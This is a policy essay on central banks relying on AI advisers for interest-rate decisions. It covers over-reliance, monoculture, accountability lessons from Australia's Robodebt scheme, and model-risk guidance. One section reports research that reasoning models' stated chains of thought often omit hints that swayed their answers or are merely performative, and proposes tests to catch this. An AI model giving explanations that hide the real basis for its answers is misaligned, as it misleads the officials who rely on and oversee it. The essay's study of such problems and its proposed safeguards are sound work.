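A short run of good advice can make people too trusting. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. A central bank that tried out an adviser for a year would see its advice at about eight rate meetings, fewer than the ten correct suggestions the radiologists saw first.

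Laboratory studies may exaggerate the danger. In a clinical trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who received a chatbot's report and those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the result would have been the same if the doctors had ignored the report. Selective adherence isn't inevitable either. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. The advice flattered them and favoured the side they already leaned towards, but on average it moved them away from that side.

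None of these participants set interest rates. Committee members know their field better than the caseworkers knew food assistance, but they get far less feedback than radiologists do, so it is hard to say which group they would resemble.

### Explanations, delay and writing a judgement first

Results conflict on whether making an AI adviser explain itself reduces over-reliance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. They recovered from wrong advice 27.5 percent of the time when they saw only the system's prediction, and 47.5 percent of the time when they also saw an explanation written by a language model. They also accepted more of the right advice when they saw the explanation.

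*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that when the AI system was wrong, showing people its verdict with its evidence and reasoning cut their odds of a right answer by more than half. Accuracy did not fall significantly when people saw the verdict alone or when the verdict was left out. The harm seems to have come from combining a wrong conclusion with a persuasive case for it.

Citations can mislead in the same way. Chanda and colleagues looked at cases where a physician had been right and the AI system wrong. Physicians gave up the right answer in 2 of 25 cases when none of the cited sources seemed to support the system's answer, and in 15 of 23 when at least one seemed to. The samples are small, but the gap is very large. This result complicates an earlier finding, summarised in *PaperTrail* (2026), that explanations increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike, while sources people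 can verify reduce over-reliance.

Explanations may help when readers can check them, which would reconcile these results. Everything needed to test an explanation of an LSAT question is on the page, but a cited medical paper can be genuine and relevant and still not settle the case. Briefings on interest rates are more like the medical questions. Checking also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

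Another remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. In 2021 the computer scientists Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that required users to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than adding an explanation did, although users liked the most effective ones least. Writing down an answer first is not enough, because all of Chanda's physicians did so and some still abandoned a right answer. But a first answer does keep some influence. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made a forecast about a municipal task, saw recommendations from two AI sources, and then gave about a third of the weight to their own first judgement.

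A rate-setting committee could act on all of these findings with fairly little extra work. Each member would submit a forecast and a preferred rate before opening the adviser's briefing. The briefing would present the evidence and the adviser's forecast, and any recommended rate would come later in a separate document. Some members would probably anchor on their own first number, but the bank would at least have a record of their views before the adviser influenced them.

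### Why stated reasoning may not be the real reason

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Officials can inspect this text, but the model produces it along with the answer, and it may leave out whatever determined that answer. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its conclusion.

Researchers can plant a hint to test whether a model's explanation discloses what influenced its answer. They ask a question, then ask it again with a clue that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint must have influenced it, and an honest explanation would include that. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20 percent of the time. The other explanations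 might give sensible arguments for an answer that the model had picked up from the hint.

In other tests, researchers cut the reasoning short, paraphrase it or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same despite a serious mistake in the steps that supposedly led to it, it didn't depend on those steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a chain of thought can be "performative", continuing long after the model has reached its answer.

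Stated reasoning still has some value. The same paper notes that it tends to be faithful when a model needs the steps to solve the problem, as a person needs paper for long division. Reasoning models also do better on these tests than older models that answer directly. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, and that models can appear faithful yet leave out key factors. A central bank therefore can't rely on a general faithfulness score and has to test its adviser on the bank's own questions.

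The earlier check for flattery can easily include such a test. Staff add a remark that the chair favours a rate rise and, if the recommendation goes up, check whether the adviser's stated reasons include the remark. They can also change a step in the reasoning, such as reducing an inflation gap from 1.7 points to 0.7, and have the adviser continue from there. If it still recommends the same rise, it did not base that recommendation on the inflation gap. Passing both tests would not prove that the stated reasoning is complete, since staff can only test for influences they have thought of.

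### Human experts are opaque too

Supporters of deference reasonably reply that a governor can't inspect the chief economist's thinking either. People often reach a view by intuition and find the reasons afterwards, and committees have always relied on such people. If officials could never defer to advice they can't inspect, they could hardly take advice from anyone. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments, participants were about as willing to follow a human expert as an algorithm.

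In one respect, an AI adviser is easier to examine than an economist. Staff can give the same model a thousand invented recessions, changing one fact each time, and see which facts change its forecast. An economist would not sit through that many cases, and would remember the earlier ones when judging the later ones.

Danielsson argues in *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker* that senior officials need to understand how advice from AI differs from advice from human specialists, and that some of the differences favour the humans. Officials have worked with economists throughout their careers and know roughly how they go wrong, for instance by staying too close to the consensus. A language model can make mistakes that no economist would, such as changing its forecast because the date at the top of the page has changed. An economist also has a reputation to lose, and can explain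 a month later why they gave bad advice. A model asked to explain its earlier advice will generate a new explanation, which may have little to do with why it gave that advice.

So the reply shows that officials should sometimes defer to advice they can't inspect, but not that AI advisers have earned the trust that good economists have. They have to earn it task by task. A committee could reasonably defer on next month's inflation if the adviser had a long track record on such forecasts, because the members probably have little information that the adviser lacks and any error will show up within weeks. For a two-year forecast in a banking panic, there are few precedents and mistakes are expensive, so the committee should weigh the adviser's forecast alongside other advice.

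### When many institutions ask the same few models

Consulting several advisers helps only if they make different mistakes. In VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence as a central banker*, Danielsson and his co-authors imagined a Bank of England Bot, or "BoB". They expected AI to start in low-level roles and take on more of central banks' core functions as the technology improved and saved money. Each central bank might have its own version, but if the versions were too similar, the world would effectively have one adviser.

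*Algorithmic monoculture* is the use of the same or very similar models by many decision-makers. Suppose 20 central banks each have an adviser that misses the signs of a coming crisis 5 percent of the time. If the advisers' errors are unrelated, the chance that ten or more banks miss the same crisis is about one in 90 million. If all 20 use the same adviser, the chance that every bank misses it is 5 percent. No bank would see the difference in its own adviser's record. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out this problem formally in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their work as showing that a shared rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than more varied judgements would.

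A formula shows how much a second opinion is worth. If *N* forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ (the Greek letter rho), their average is as good as that of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which three different companies developed. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. On that figure, consulting all three is worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and even a hundred such models would be worth only 1.3. Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1.

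Consulting more copies of the same model adds very little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten AI agents running on one model trade on their forecasts and found that together they were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Asking a model to play different characters doesn't help much either. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) collected 118,400 economic forecasts from more than 2,000 invented personas, and the forecasts clustered much more tightly than those of human experts. This weakens any plan to create debate by having one model play both a hawk and a dove.

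These correlations may exaggerate the problem. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every yes-or-no question would have perfectly correlated errors without copying each other, because the outcome alone would determine each error. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that estimated monoculture can virtually disappear when the analyst makes different choices, including what to count as independent. Spiro's models are also old, and more accurate models may make fewer of the same mistakes. Spiro also found no clear evidence that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, though the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

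Shared errors would matter most in a financial crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue that AI could stabilise the financial system or make it riskier, depending partly on the objectives people give it, and that its speed will probably make future crises more intense. If commercial banks used similar models to decide when to sell, they might all sell at once. A supervisor using a similar model could have missed the danger for the same reason the banks did.

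Central banks can reduce this risk without accepting worse advice. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. A bank choosing a second adviser should therefore look for one that is about as accurate as the first but makes different mistakes. It can measure both on past forecasts. It should also ask which models its voting members consult privately, because two official systems add little variety if every member consults the same chatbot before a vote.

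If the bank keeps its human forecasters in practice, their errors will still differ from the AI's. They may also be the only fallback. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, warns that institutions can't just turn off AI systems they have come to depend on, because the shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents. To find out how dependent it is before a crisis, a central bank could prepare one rate decision a year without its AI adviser.

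## Who answers for a decision that an AI advised

Even a committee with good reasons to defer to an AI adviser has to justify its decisions to people who never saw the advice. *Accountability* means having to give reasons for a decision to a body that can question those reasons, judge them and impose consequences. The Fed answers mainly to Congress, which can call the chairman to hearings and rewrite the mandate. The Senate can also refuse to confirm a governor.

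Consequences alone don't make officials accountable. When President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics on the day of a weak jobs report, nobody had yet examined how the bureau produced its figures. Officials who see this learn which results are unwelcome, but not whether their methods are sound.

### Transparency, explainability and liability

People often confuse accountability with transparency, explainability and legal liability. Transparency means outsiders can see information about a decision. The Fed releases its Tealbooks after about five years, but by then some of the officials who relied on them have left. Explainability means a person can understand how a system reached its result, whether or not anyone has to defend that result. Legal liability means a court can punish someone or order them to pay. A central banker who honestly misjudges inflation is generally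 not liable to people who lost their jobs, but still has to answer to the legislature. An AI adviser can produce explanations, and a court might hold its supplier liable for a defect. But the adviser itself has no office or reputation to lose, so accountability has to rest with people.

Independent agencies have a heavier duty to give reasons because voters can't remove their leaders. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued that a democracy should give such power to unelected officials only on strict conditions. The legislature should set a clear goal that people can monitor, and should keep the big choices about values for itself. The agency should publish the principles that guide its discretion. These conditions are harder to meet when the mandate is contested. Congress has not said how to weigh employment against inflation, so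 it has to judge the Fed's reasons as well as the inflation rate to tell whether the Fed did what the law requires.

Warsh's *Commanding Heights* (2025), written a year before he became chairman, also argued that an institution's duty to explain itself grows with its power. He supported independence in monetary policy but wanted serious questioning and strong oversight when results are poor. He blamed the recent inflation partly on central bankers' faith in "black-box" economic models and their belief that they were bystanders to forces outside their control. An AI adviser could encourage both errors, because it is harder to inspect than those models and gives officials something new to blame.

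### Whether a human final decision is enough

In November 2026 Warsh said that "humans are the designers and the builders, and humans must be the deciders", as Stan reported. *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh* (2026) addressed a conference on AI's effect on the economy, held by the Fed's task force on productivity and jobs, so it would be a stretch to read the sentence as a rule for how the FOMC should use AI advice.

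He had used the same word about human advisers earlier in the year. At a Senate hearing, he said that the members of that task force were "not the deciders" and that "the 19 of us around the FOMC" would judge their conclusions, according to *Warnock Pushes Federal Reserve Chair Kevin Warsh to Implement Artificial Intelligence Policy*, from Senator Raphael Warnock's office. Only twelve of the 19 vote. His statement makes clear who has the authority to decide, but not whether they can judge the advice.

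The claim that a human final decision is enough to keep officials accountable depends on four premises:

1. The official understands the advice well enough to judge it.
2. The official has time to do so.
3. The official can refuse the advice.
4. Others will hold the official to the decision.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that rely on such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can satisfy them by having someone approve each result without reading it. Fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

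Green mainly objects to the first premise. Most of the research he reviewed found that people judge the quality of algorithmic advice badly and often overrule it in the wrong cases. Later experiments, including the one with food-assistance caseworkers, had more mixed results, but rate-setters would still struggle to tell good advice from bad on the day of the vote.

Green also cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated decisions about bail or sentencing. Seeing a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk made them give more weight to risk relative to other considerations. A similar effect on a rate-setting committee would change its λ. If the adviser provided detailed forecasts of inflation but little information about jobs, members might become more hawkish without noticing, even though each still voted freely.

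The second premise usually holds for a rate-setting committee, because members get their papers in advance. It could fail in an emergency, when members might have only a few hours to consider advice about a banking panic.

The third premise is true in law, since any member may vote against a recommendation. In practice, blame may make refusal costly. Suppose a member expects three times as much criticism for rejecting advice that proves right as for following advice that proves wrong. If *q* is the chance that the advice is wrong, the member minimises expected criticism by rejecting it only when

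*q* > 3(1 − *q*)

which means when *q* is above 75 percent. A member who thought the advice had a 60 percent chance of being wrong would still follow it. A committee can reduce this pressure by asking members to justify agreement with the adviser as fully as disagreement.

The fourth premise is the most important for accountability, and Green thinks that rules on human oversight weaken accountability. His main example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation" despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, so the blame fell on the people who operated the system even though senior officials had chosen to use it.

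The FOMC's members are senior officials, so they can't shift blame downwards in quite this way. They could still blame their staff for a poor prompt, or the supplier for a poor model. Either explanation might be true, but the public would still have nobody who answers for the interest rate.

Courts have also made it less clear who is responsible for a decision that a computer advised. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a computer's risk score when sentencing, and upheld one sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that using one that does requires a better defence. An AI adviser can likewise improve a central bank's decisions only by changing some of them, so it would be more honest for officials to admit its influence and answer for the result.

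Green would instead make the institution justify the tool before anyone uses it. The agency would explain in writing why an algorithm suits the task and show by experiment that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then review the case and could reject it. He thinks algorithms may suit pure prediction but not decisions that balance a prediction against other considerations. By that standard, an AI inflation forecast would be easier to justify than an AI recommendation on rates.

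Independent agencies would have to adapt this plan. A legislature with a veto over each model could keep rejecting advisers until it found one with the λ it preferred. A safer arrangement would have the legislature approve general rules for adopting advisers and the central bank publish evidence that each adviser meets them.

### What Robodebt did

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when officials adopt a system without answering for it. The Department of Human Services began the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11. The target was A$1.7 billion over five years, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*. By Christmas 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 debt notices a week, LSJ reports.

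The scheme compared welfare records with annual income figures from the tax office. It relied heavily on *income averaging*, which spreads a year's income evenly across the year, although benefit amounts depended on what people earned each fortnight.

In an invented example, a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight. The student earned nothing while on the benefit, so the payments were correct. Averaging spreads the year's A$26,000 evenly, at A$1,000 a fortnight, which implies an overpayment of A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights on the benefit. The student would receive a demand for A$5,200 that they did not owe.

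*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written for The Conversation by an expert who reported to the official inquiry, explains that the method assumed people had stable earnings all year. This is unlikely for anyone without standard full-time work, especially students. Robodebt was easy to explain because anyone could follow the arithmetic, but that did not stop it.

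The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and broke the Social Security Act. Its report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled the debts based on averaging.

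### Who failed to question it

Catherine Holmes, the Robodebt royal commissioner, found it remarkable how little interest officials showed in whether the scheme was legal, and how far public servants went to oblige ministers who wanted savings. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) also records her dismay at dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Four bodies that might have checked it, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, did not effectively hinder it.

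According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the tribunal had ruled against income averaging in numerous individual cases. But the people running the scheme could ignore those rulings, and it carried on for everyone else. The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level decisions that reach significant conclusions of law, and that departments tell senior officials about important rulings.

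According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Royal Commission's report said that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, thought the failure lay in human judgement about what the machine could do. Both can be right, but they point to different remedies. A caseworker who looked at the student's payslips would have caught the A$5,200 error. But many senior officials had the chance to stop the whole scheme and didn't, and adding a reviewer to each case would not have given them a reason to ask whether averaging was lawful.

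Robodebt applied a fixed rule to huge numbers of people, whereas a rate-setting committee makes one decision at a time, and its expert members debate it. Robodebt also wasn't a language model, and it issued demands, while an AI adviser only informs the committee. These differences make a blatant error less likely to survive in a rate decision.

Other differences make an error harder to correct. The student had payslips and could appeal, but a worker who loses a job after a mistaken rate rise can't show that the adviser caused it, and no tribunal hears appeals against interest rates. The public depends almost entirely on the reasons the committee gives. The clearest similarity is that decision-makers can have a motive not to question the system. Ministers wanted the savings that Robodebt was expected to produce, and a committee that wants to avoid a painful rate rise might question an adviser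 too little when it forecasts that inflation will fall by itself.

### When a legislature asks why

In the worked example, where inflation is 1.7 points too high, an AI adviser recommends no change in the policy rate, and the committee votes nine to three to follow it. A year later inflation has risen further, and a legislative committee asks why the central bank left the rate unchanged.

Saying "the model recommended it" doesn't establish who is responsible for a decision, because several sets of beliefs and priorities lead to the same recommendation. If revised data now showed that unemployment was only 0.5 points too high at the time, the recommendation alone wouldn't reveal whether it was based on an overestimate of unemployment or on a high priority for reducing it.

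| λ used | Unemployment gap assumed | Recommendation at the time | Recommendation with the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Almost no change | Rise of 1.8 points |
| 1 | 1 | Almost no change | Rise of 0.8 points |
| 2 | 0.5 | Almost no change | Almost no change |

If λ, the weight on employment, was 0.5, the committee held the rate because somebody badly overestimated unemployment, and the legislature should ask about the data. If λ was 2, the estimate was right and the committee held the rate because it gave employment a high weight. Legislators who think that weight misreads the law can say so or change the law. If nobody recorded λ and the assumed gap, they can't tell which criticism is fair.

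The decision may also have been reasonable but unlucky. If the adviser had put the chance of such high inflation at 20 percent and members had weighed that risk, one bad outcome would be weak evidence that they decided badly. To show this, they would need a written record of the probability from before the vote.

| Record | What it would help a legislature find out |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Which adviser the committee used, and whether an expert can test it |
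| All instructions and prompts | Whether anyone steered the advice |
| Data and documents, with dates, including those the search left out | Whether the evidence was wrong or one-sided |
| Forecasts with probabilities | Whether members knew the risks |
| Weights, and who chose them | Whether the priorities were the committee's own |
| Rejected options, with reasons | Whether the committee considered a rate rise |
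| Members' views before and after the advice, with dissents | How much the adviser changed, and who warned against it |

Staff should keep the adviser's answers as well as the means of producing them, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The bank also needs continued access to the version of the model it used, because a version number is of little use to investigators once the supplier has withdrawn the model.

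The records should cover every run. Suppose the adviser recommends a rate rise in 20 percent of runs. An official who wants that answer and tries ten times has an 89 percent chance of getting it at least once, and could then circulate only that briefing as the adviser's recommendation. The Royal Commission addressed a related practice when it recommended that departments document any decision not to have draft legal advice put into final form, along with the reasons. A central bank could apply the same rule to AI briefings that staff produce and set aside.

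Missing records make accountability slow and expensive. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme said it had to quote emails and briefs at length because direct evidence of what happened was so scarce. It obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. A Senate committee had already investigated the scheme, and its report, *Accountability and justice* (Parliament of Australia, 2022), has a section on "the deliberate withholding of information". Among other remedies, the Royal Commission recommended standards for documenting important decisions and discussions.

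### What to publish, and when

A central bank can keep a record of its AI adviser's work without publishing it at once. If traders had the adviser's model version, prompts and weights, they could run it on new data and predict its next recommendation before the committee saw it. A briefing might also name a commercial bank in difficulty, and publishing the name could start the bank run that the committee hoped to prevent.

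Early disclosure can also make debate less frank. A member willing to explore a high λ in private may not want that reported the next day. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat studied the FOMC before and after 1993, when members learned that the public would be able to read transcripts of their meetings. After that, less experienced members came better prepared but also conformed more, and the researchers judged that the better preparation outweighed the conformity. This suggests that secrecy can harm the quality of debate as well as help it.

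The Royal Commission said that calling something a Cabinet document should not be enough to keep it confidential, and that the government should have to identify a public interest in withholding it. Under the same test, the committee could withhold the name of the troubled bank, but probably not the fact that it used an AI adviser or the name of the supplier.

A central bank could publish the rest on its existing timetable. It could publish the adviser's tasks before using it. The minutes, released three weeks after a decision, could include the weights at which the recommendation would have changed. The full record could follow with the transcripts after five years. That is too long for a legislature that suspects a serious fault, so independent auditors should be able to examine everything in confidence much sooner. The Royal Commission recommended something similar for automated decisions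 in government services, including expert access to algorithms and a body with power to audit them. The Australian government accepted its recommendations at least in principle but promised only to consider creating the audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

Some weights may be too sensitive to publish even after three weeks, because investors could use each member's λ to predict later votes. The minutes could instead give the range of weights without naming members. Legislators would then know which priorities the committee had considered, but would have to wait to learn who held them.

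### Who can change the adviser

All these records depend on the bank knowing which adviser it used. If a private company runs the model on its own computers, it can replace the model, adjust its filters or change the standing instructions that many suppliers add to every request. Any of these changes could shift the advice from one meeting to the next. A supplier that could change λ unnoticed would have an influence that no minister has, yet laws on central bank independence mostly guard against ministers.

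The supplier may also have a stake in the decision. AI companies depend on investors to pay for their expansion, and Warsh told the Senate that they would lose access to capital if they disappointed. Lower interest rates generally make such funding cheaper. Senator Raphael Warnock complained at the same hearing that all three people Warsh had chosen for the task force on productivity and jobs had worked for or with AI labs. Warsh replied that one was an academic who had studied how earlier technologies displaced workers. Warnock could at least look up their careers and question Warsh about them in public, which he could not do with an unannounced change to a model.

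A government could also influence the adviser through the company that supplies it. According to Rugaber, the Fed now calls AI "super intelligence" because President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term. That change is minor and public. But a president who wanted lower rates could pressure a supplier that depended on government contracts, and the central bank might notice only that its briefings had become slightly more dovish.

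The strongest protection is for the bank to run a fixed copy of the model on its own computers. Before each meeting, staff can then check the copy's digital fingerprint, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the model. The bank would have to maintain the system itself, and the best models may not be available to run this way.

If the supplier hosts the model, the bank can only test how the model behaves. Staff could keep a secret set of questions about trade-offs between jobs and inflation, and ask them before every meeting. Suppose the adviser normally favours jobs in half of its answers, and an update raises this to 60 percent. With 200 questions, and answers that vary independently, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large between two rounds about one time in 20. With 1,000 questions, chance would almost never produce such a difference, so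 staff could be confident that something had changed. They still wouldn't know who had changed it or why, and they would miss a change that affected only advice on banking crises if none of the questions covered that subject.

Contracts can cover some of the gaps. They should require the supplier to announce every change in advance, disclose its standing instructions, report any government request to alter the model, and keep old versions available for as long as the bank keeps its records. They should also require it to keep the bank's questions confidential, because knowing about a sudden run of prompts on an emergency rate cut would be valuable to anyone trading bonds. These terms offer little protection if the bank can't stop using the supplier. A central bank that has a second supplier, or staff who can still write the briefing themselves, can refuse a suspect update in the week before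 a vote.

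## What model risk guidance requires

Commercial banks depend on models that few of their managers understand, for example to decide who gets a loan or how much capital to hold against losses. Regulators have long advised these banks on how to test such models. The advice doesn't cover a central bank's own decisions, but a central bank could use much of it to check an AI adviser.

### SR 11-7 and effective challenge

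The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out the American approach in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Fed's letter. It deals with *model risk*, the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model output.

SR 11-7 defines a model as a method that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs may be expert opinions, but the output has to be numerical. An AI adviser would count as a model if it forecast inflation of 2.6 percent, but probably not if it drafted three policy options in prose, although the options might influence a committee more. SR 11-7 says in a footnote that banks should also control their qualitative methods rigorously, but it doesn't explain how.

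Developers start by writing down the model's purpose. They have to show that their data suit that purpose, explain the method's weaknesses and compare the method with alternatives. They also test extreme inputs to find out where the model stops working. The regulators suggested giving decision-makers a range of results, since a single figure can look more precise than it is.

People who neither built the model nor use it then *validate* it, or check that it does what it is supposed to do. They examine whether the design makes sense, monitor the model as conditions change, and compare its forecasts with what happened. SR 11-7 called for every model, including those bought from suppliers, to be reviewed at least once a year and validated again after any material change. Good governance meant giving somebody clear responsibility for each of these jobs and the authority to restrict a model's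 use.

All of this depends on *effective challenge*, in which objective and informed people find a model's limitations and get it changed. They need the right incentives and enough competence and influence. A central bank might struggle to find people with all three. The team that built an AI adviser knows it best but wants it to succeed, an outside academic can't stop the bank from using it, and a committee member who could stop it may not know how to test a language model. A small testing unit that reported directly to the whole committee would come closer to having all three.

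The Fed and the OCC also warned that a model's users tend not to challenge results that benefit them. Selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it matches one's existing views, creates a similar risk on a rate-setting committee.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and validation but lets banks vary the effort with the risk. A model's *inherent risk* depends on factors such as its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data. Its *materiality* depends on what the bank uses it for and how serious the consequences of its output could be. For an immaterial model, a bank may only need to list it, monitor it and notice if its role grows. This approach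 suits AI advisers because the same language model might edit minutes in one office and forecast inflation in another.

The regulators also narrowed the definition of a model, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted. It now covers only "complex" quantitative methods, which excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A public body that copied this definition would exempt some dangerous systems, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme, which did its damage with income averaging, a form of simple arithmetic.

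Model risk now means the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A central bank that applied that definition only to its own finances would overlook most of the harm it can do, because setting the wrong interest rate mainly hurts workers and borrowers.

The regulators expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too. The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for failing to follow it. They may still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

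The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23, published in 2023, sets a broader standard for British banks. Its five principles for model risk cover how banks identify, govern, develop and validate models, and how they limit the damage when a model falls short. It also expects each bank to make a named senior manager accountable for the whole framework.

| | SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | SR 26-2 (US, 2026) | SS1/23 (UK, 2023) |
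|---|---|---|---|
| Output that makes something a model | Quantitative | Quantitative, from a complex method | Quantitative or qualitative |
| Main audience | All banks, in proportion to their use of models | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks allowed to use their own models to calculate capital requirements |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No fixed interval | Depends on the model's importance |
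| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not excluded |

The top row matters most for an AI adviser because, under the British definition, a system that sorts speeches into "hawkish" and "dovish" or drafts policy options could count as a model even if it never produces a number.

### Why the regulators left out generative AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, including language models, and agentic AI, which can act by itself. The regulators say in a footnote that they excluded these models because the models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI. Banks should rely on their existing risk management to decide what controls they need for the excluded kinds.

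This approach has some merit. SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years, whereas detailed instructions for testing the language models of April 2026 might have been out of date by the end of the year. A bank following them could then have run the wrong tests and believed itself safe.

American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that regulators had left bankers to sort out AI, especially agentic AI, for themselves. An opinion article in the same publication, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks are still obliged to face the risks despite the exclusion. Some banks had not asked for an exclusion. Six months earlier, the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, had called for clearer guidance but still considered the 2011 text an effective foundation, even for banks adopting AI (CBA 2025).

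The critics have the better argument about principles, because the old guidance already explained how to handle new models. If a bank could not validate a new model before using it, SR 11-7 told the bank to record that fact, warn the model's users and add other controls. SR 26-2 gives similar advice for models that a bank needs urgently. Regulators can give this advice without knowing how the technology will develop. Inherent risk rises with complexity, so the exclusion removes some of the riskiest models from guidance that is supposed to apply in proportion to risk.

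The exclusion may be temporary. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the three regulators planned to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". They do not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

By June, regulators had already begun to ask about AI in routine examinations (PYMNTS, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, thinks examiners can apply existing tools (*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, 2026). Others want new rules, and state attorneys general have urged Congress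 to move in the opposite direction from the federal regulators (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026).

In November the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its own examiners, which it plans to update regularly. The OCC says it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a human reviewed and approved it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework sets no new requirements for banks. But the framework does suggest how validation might adapt to models that change continuously or give different answers to the same question.

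The OCC's framework ranks uses of AI by their possible consequences, how much authority people give the AI and how closely they supervise it, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft internal documents. That is sensible for a commercial bank, but in a central bank the internal document might be the briefing for a rate decision, and drafting it could be one of the most consequential things an AI system does there.

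### Rules for the institutions themselves

SR 11-7, SR 26-2, SS1/23 and the OCC's framework apply to the banks that regulators supervise. A Fed examiner can ask a commercial bank how it tested its credit model, but under these documents nobody is responsible for asking the Federal Open Market Committee how it tested an inflation forecast. Public institutions are covered by other rules, which vary by institution.

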